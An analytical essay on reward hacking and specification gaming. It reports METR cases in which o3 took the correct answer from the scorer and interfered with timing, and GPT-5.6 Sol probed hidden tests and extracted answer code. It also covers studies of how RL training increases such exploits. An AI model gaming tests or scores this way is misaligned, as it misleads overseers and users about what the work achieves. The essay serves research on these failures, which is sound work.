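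In one task, much like Sakana's, o3 had to write a fast kernel. It wrote a program that took the correct answer from the scorer and interfered with the timing. When METR asked whether this plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" all ten times. Misunderstanding the request did not cause the wrong behaviour, though it could have in older systems that had no information about people's aims.

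METR also tried various added instructions on another task, running o3 20 times with each. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task as intended, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with real research. Twenty runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested several models in eight settings and found that explicit prohibitions substantially reduced exploits but did not eliminate them.

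METR had paid people to attempt its tasks, with more money for higher scores, but it knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. People had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

### One model, three time horizons

A year later, cheating made one of METR's main measurements almost meaningless for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same supporting software. In one task it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

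| How METR counts a run with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solving it honestly three times, failing honestly three times and cheating four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating runs are excluded and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon depends on where the success rate crosses 50%, so the rule for counting cheating can change it a lot when cheating is concentrated in the long tasks.

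Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does what the user asked, but it underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success measures how well the model gets high scores. Leaving those runs out would be fair only if cheating were unrelated to difficulty, and it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust, but judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the 11.3-hour figure is close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model.

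OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post, although METR says their review did not change its conclusions. METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so easy to see, since OpenAI had detected and shared similar incidents. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less of this behaviour, because that model might have learned to evade detection.

### Why a policy need not seek its score

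Both cases bear on an argument that learned policies are less prone than explicit searches to exploit errors in a score:

1. An explicit maximiser returns whatever scores highest among the options it examines. If the score overrates one of them, that option can win because of the error.
2. A learned policy repeats the kinds of action that training reinforced.
3. It can do so without representing the score or comparing options by it.
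4. So an error in the score attracts a maximiser whenever the search reaches it, but a policy exploits it only if training happened to reinforce behaviour that does so.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes the case for the second and third steps. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the program changes the network's weights after each action by

step size × reward × gradient of log π(action | situation)

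Here π is the probability the network gave the action. A positive reward makes the action more probable in similar situations, and a larger reward makes a larger change. Most versions first subtract the average reward, so that actions with below-average rewards become less probable. The reward controls how training changes the network but is not an input to it, so the network can learn habits that earn reward without learning anything about the reward itself.

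Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* only if, when it must choose between the two, it reliably takes the reward rather than completing the task. He argues that this kind of training will not normally produce such an agent. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on a discussion forum, the writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of training algorithms. For example, a system that runs a tree search guided by predicted reward compares options by that prediction when it acts.

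In two further posts from 2022, *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* and *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, Turner argued against building agents that aim for a high evaluation from a grader. Any realistic grader overrates some plans, and such an agent gains by finding them, so the grader has to become more reliable as the agent becomes more capable. An agent that wants the outcome itself has no such incentive. If it wants a fast program, for example, rather than a low reading on the stopwatch, it gains nothing by stopping the stopwatch.

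Sakana's search is an agent of the second sort by design, since it selected kernels only by how fast they ran and whether they passed the check. It supports the first step of the argument. But the language models that proposed kernels included o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both trained with reinforcement learning, so some exploits may have begun as habits from that training, which the search then selected and spread.

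### Cheating that carries over from training

METR's results support the second step. The agents received no reward in its evaluations, so METR takes their cheating as evidence of something they had learned during training on similar tasks. In one programming task, agents often assumed that the answers were stored where they could read them and wrote code to do so, but there were no answers to find. A search that scored its options would have dropped this tactic after the first attempt, while a habit learned in environments where it worked could persist.

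Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested the role of training more directly. They compared four pairs of models, where developers had trained the second model from the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the second model exploited its instructions or tests more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, as one would expect if the models had learned this behavior mainly from training on code.

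Part of the increase may reflect ability, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. The size of the increase also depends on the test. It was 56% for DeepSeek-V3 and R1, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites another benchmark in which the exploit rate was 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a related model trained with reinforcement learning.

The third step fits these agents less well because, although a policy need not represent the score, these policies evidently can. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to learn about hidden tests are hard to explain unless something in its reasoning represented how METR would score the result. METR had OpenAI run an automatic classifier over o3's written reasoning from 2,752 queries, and the flagged examples that METR reviewed contained explicit reasoning about how to cheat.

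These agents may still not meet Turner's definition. The scores in METR's tasks were not the reward from training, so the agents may have learned to raise whatever score a task gives them without valuing reward as such. One setting from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues comes close to Turner's forced choice. The prompt gives a multiple-choice question and says that the grader will give the most points to a particular wrong answer. The average exploit rate in this setting was among the three highest of the eight settings. But a model might take the hint as a sign of what the user wants, and a hint in a prompt is a much weaker test than a real conflict between reward and task.

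### Learned optimisers and plans written at run time

Another reply to the argument is that training can produce an optimiser. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally for options that do well by an objective it represents. A trained network that does this is a mesa-optimiser, which is what Taufeeque and colleagues called DRC. Training selects the network for its results, so its objective has to agree with the reward only in situations that came up in training. If the two differ in a new situation, the network would search just as effectively for options that suit its own objective.

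This weakens the second step, because such a policy could work out an exploit that training never reinforced. But it doesn't show that the policy will seek the score, since the learned objective could be the task itself or something unrelated to both the task and the score. The Sokoban experiments found an internal plan but no clear measure of reward. METR examined what its agents wrote and did, which doesn't show whether their networks contain this kind of search.

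Reasoning models can compare options without a hidden search by writing out several plans, predicting how each will score and choosing one. If this kind of deliberation produces their exploits, more reasoning should lead to more of them, but if exploits are impulses that deliberation corrects, it should lead to fewer. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues varied the reasoning allowance of six models. All six exploited more with the high allowance than with the low one, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. However, two Claude models exploited most, or tied for most, with no reasoning, and every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced exploits. Both explanations probably apply, in different settings.

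### Search, prompting and training on the same loopholes

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of finding loopholes in sets of rules. A language model was given each set and asked for plans that would score well under it, and a second language model simulated the results and computed the score. The 32 historical rule sets were real regulations with later amendments removed. Those amendments had closed loopholes, so the researchers could check how many of them the model rediscovered. The researchers planted loopholes in another 20 rule sets and moved the planted loopholes to fictional worlds in 20 more.

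All four methods had the same number of attempts. Best-of-n made them all at once, while the other three worked in rounds. Iterative prompting and reinforcement learning received a growing list of rules that closed the loopholes found so far. Evolutionary prompting combined and altered earlier plans. Only reinforcement learning changed the model's weights. The table shows the share of known loopholes that each method found.

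| Method | Historical | Planted | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Iterative prompting | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Evolutionary prompting | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |

Reinforcement learning did best on the historical rules, where 91% of its strategies also matched a known loophole, compared with 79% to 84% for the other methods. Liu and colleagues conclude that search without weight updates cannot match it. This does not hold for the other two sets in their table, where evolutionary prompting was slightly ahead on planted loopholes and best-of-n led by 8.5 points on fictional ones. The table illustrates why Wahi warns against ranking these methods in general from results in one setting.

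When every penalty in the score was multiplied by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but eventually found about as many. Keeping the trained model close to the original also made little difference, although the researchers tested that on only three rule sets.

The experiment gives mixed evidence on whether the policy represents the score. Liu and colleagues report that the policy could not reliably predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher, which suggests that it found loopholes without an accurate model of the scorer. But its prompt contained the scoring rules, and a plan it wrote for buying airline tickets discussed how many points each saving would earn, so it evidently used a rough description of the score.

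An optimiser can also exploit a score by editing a prompt, without changing the model's weights. Wahi describes an automatic prompt optimiser that raised an AI judge's pass rate for explanations of product defects from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system identified defects no more precisely than before. A person can read such a prompt and delete the offending instruction, which is much easier than finding a learned behaviour in a network's weights.

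### Exploits that last

Best-of-n has to find an exploit again for each request, while training can make exploiting the test the model's usual response. Suppose a model solves a task honestly 99.9% of the time and exploits the test 0.1% of the time. An honest solution has a reward of 1 and an intended value of 1, while an exploit has a reward of 2 and an intended value of 0. Under a simplified training rule, each round multiplies the probability of each behaviour by its reward, then rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1. The odds of an exploit then double every round.

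| Training rounds | Chance of an exploit | Average score | Average intended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 51% | 1.51 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 97% | 1.97 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 2.00 | 0.00 |

After 20 rounds, a single draw almost always contains the exploit. If the designers then fix the test, an explicit search stops returning the exploit as soon as it uses the new score, but the policy keeps producing it until further training removes this behavior. This is similar to the agents that looked for answers that were not there.

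The argument is right that training has to encounter an exploit before it can reinforce it. With 256 attempts in the first round, the chance of at least one exploit is only 23%. But large training runs make so many attempts that they will probably find even rare exploits, and they may reinforce something more general than one trick. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on the historical rules found more planted and fictional loopholes than models trained on those sets directly. At its best point in training, it was ahead by more than 15 percentage points on both. Choosing that point afterwards overstates its lead, but the model had not trained on either set, so it must have learned something about finding loopholes in general.

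The value in the table seems to fall suddenly, from 0.97 at round 5 to 0.03 at round 15, although the rule never changes. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt reported abrupt drops in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), which predates the coding agents. They trained agents with flawed rewards in four simulated settings, including traffic control and blood-sugar management, and varied the agents' capability by changing features such as network size and training time. More capable agents often had a higher measured score but a lower intended value. In some cases the intended value fell sharply once capability passed a threshold.

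In one traffic simulation, the reward was the average speed of all cars, but the designers wanted short journeys. Smaller networks merged the car they controlled onto a motorway, while larger ones stopped it on the slip road because merging would have slowed the more numerous cars already there. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time, since the stopped car never arrived. These were small policies trained on one task each, with no written reasoning and no test to read. They reached the exploit through training alone, and the smaller networks' behaviour would not have warned a designer about it.
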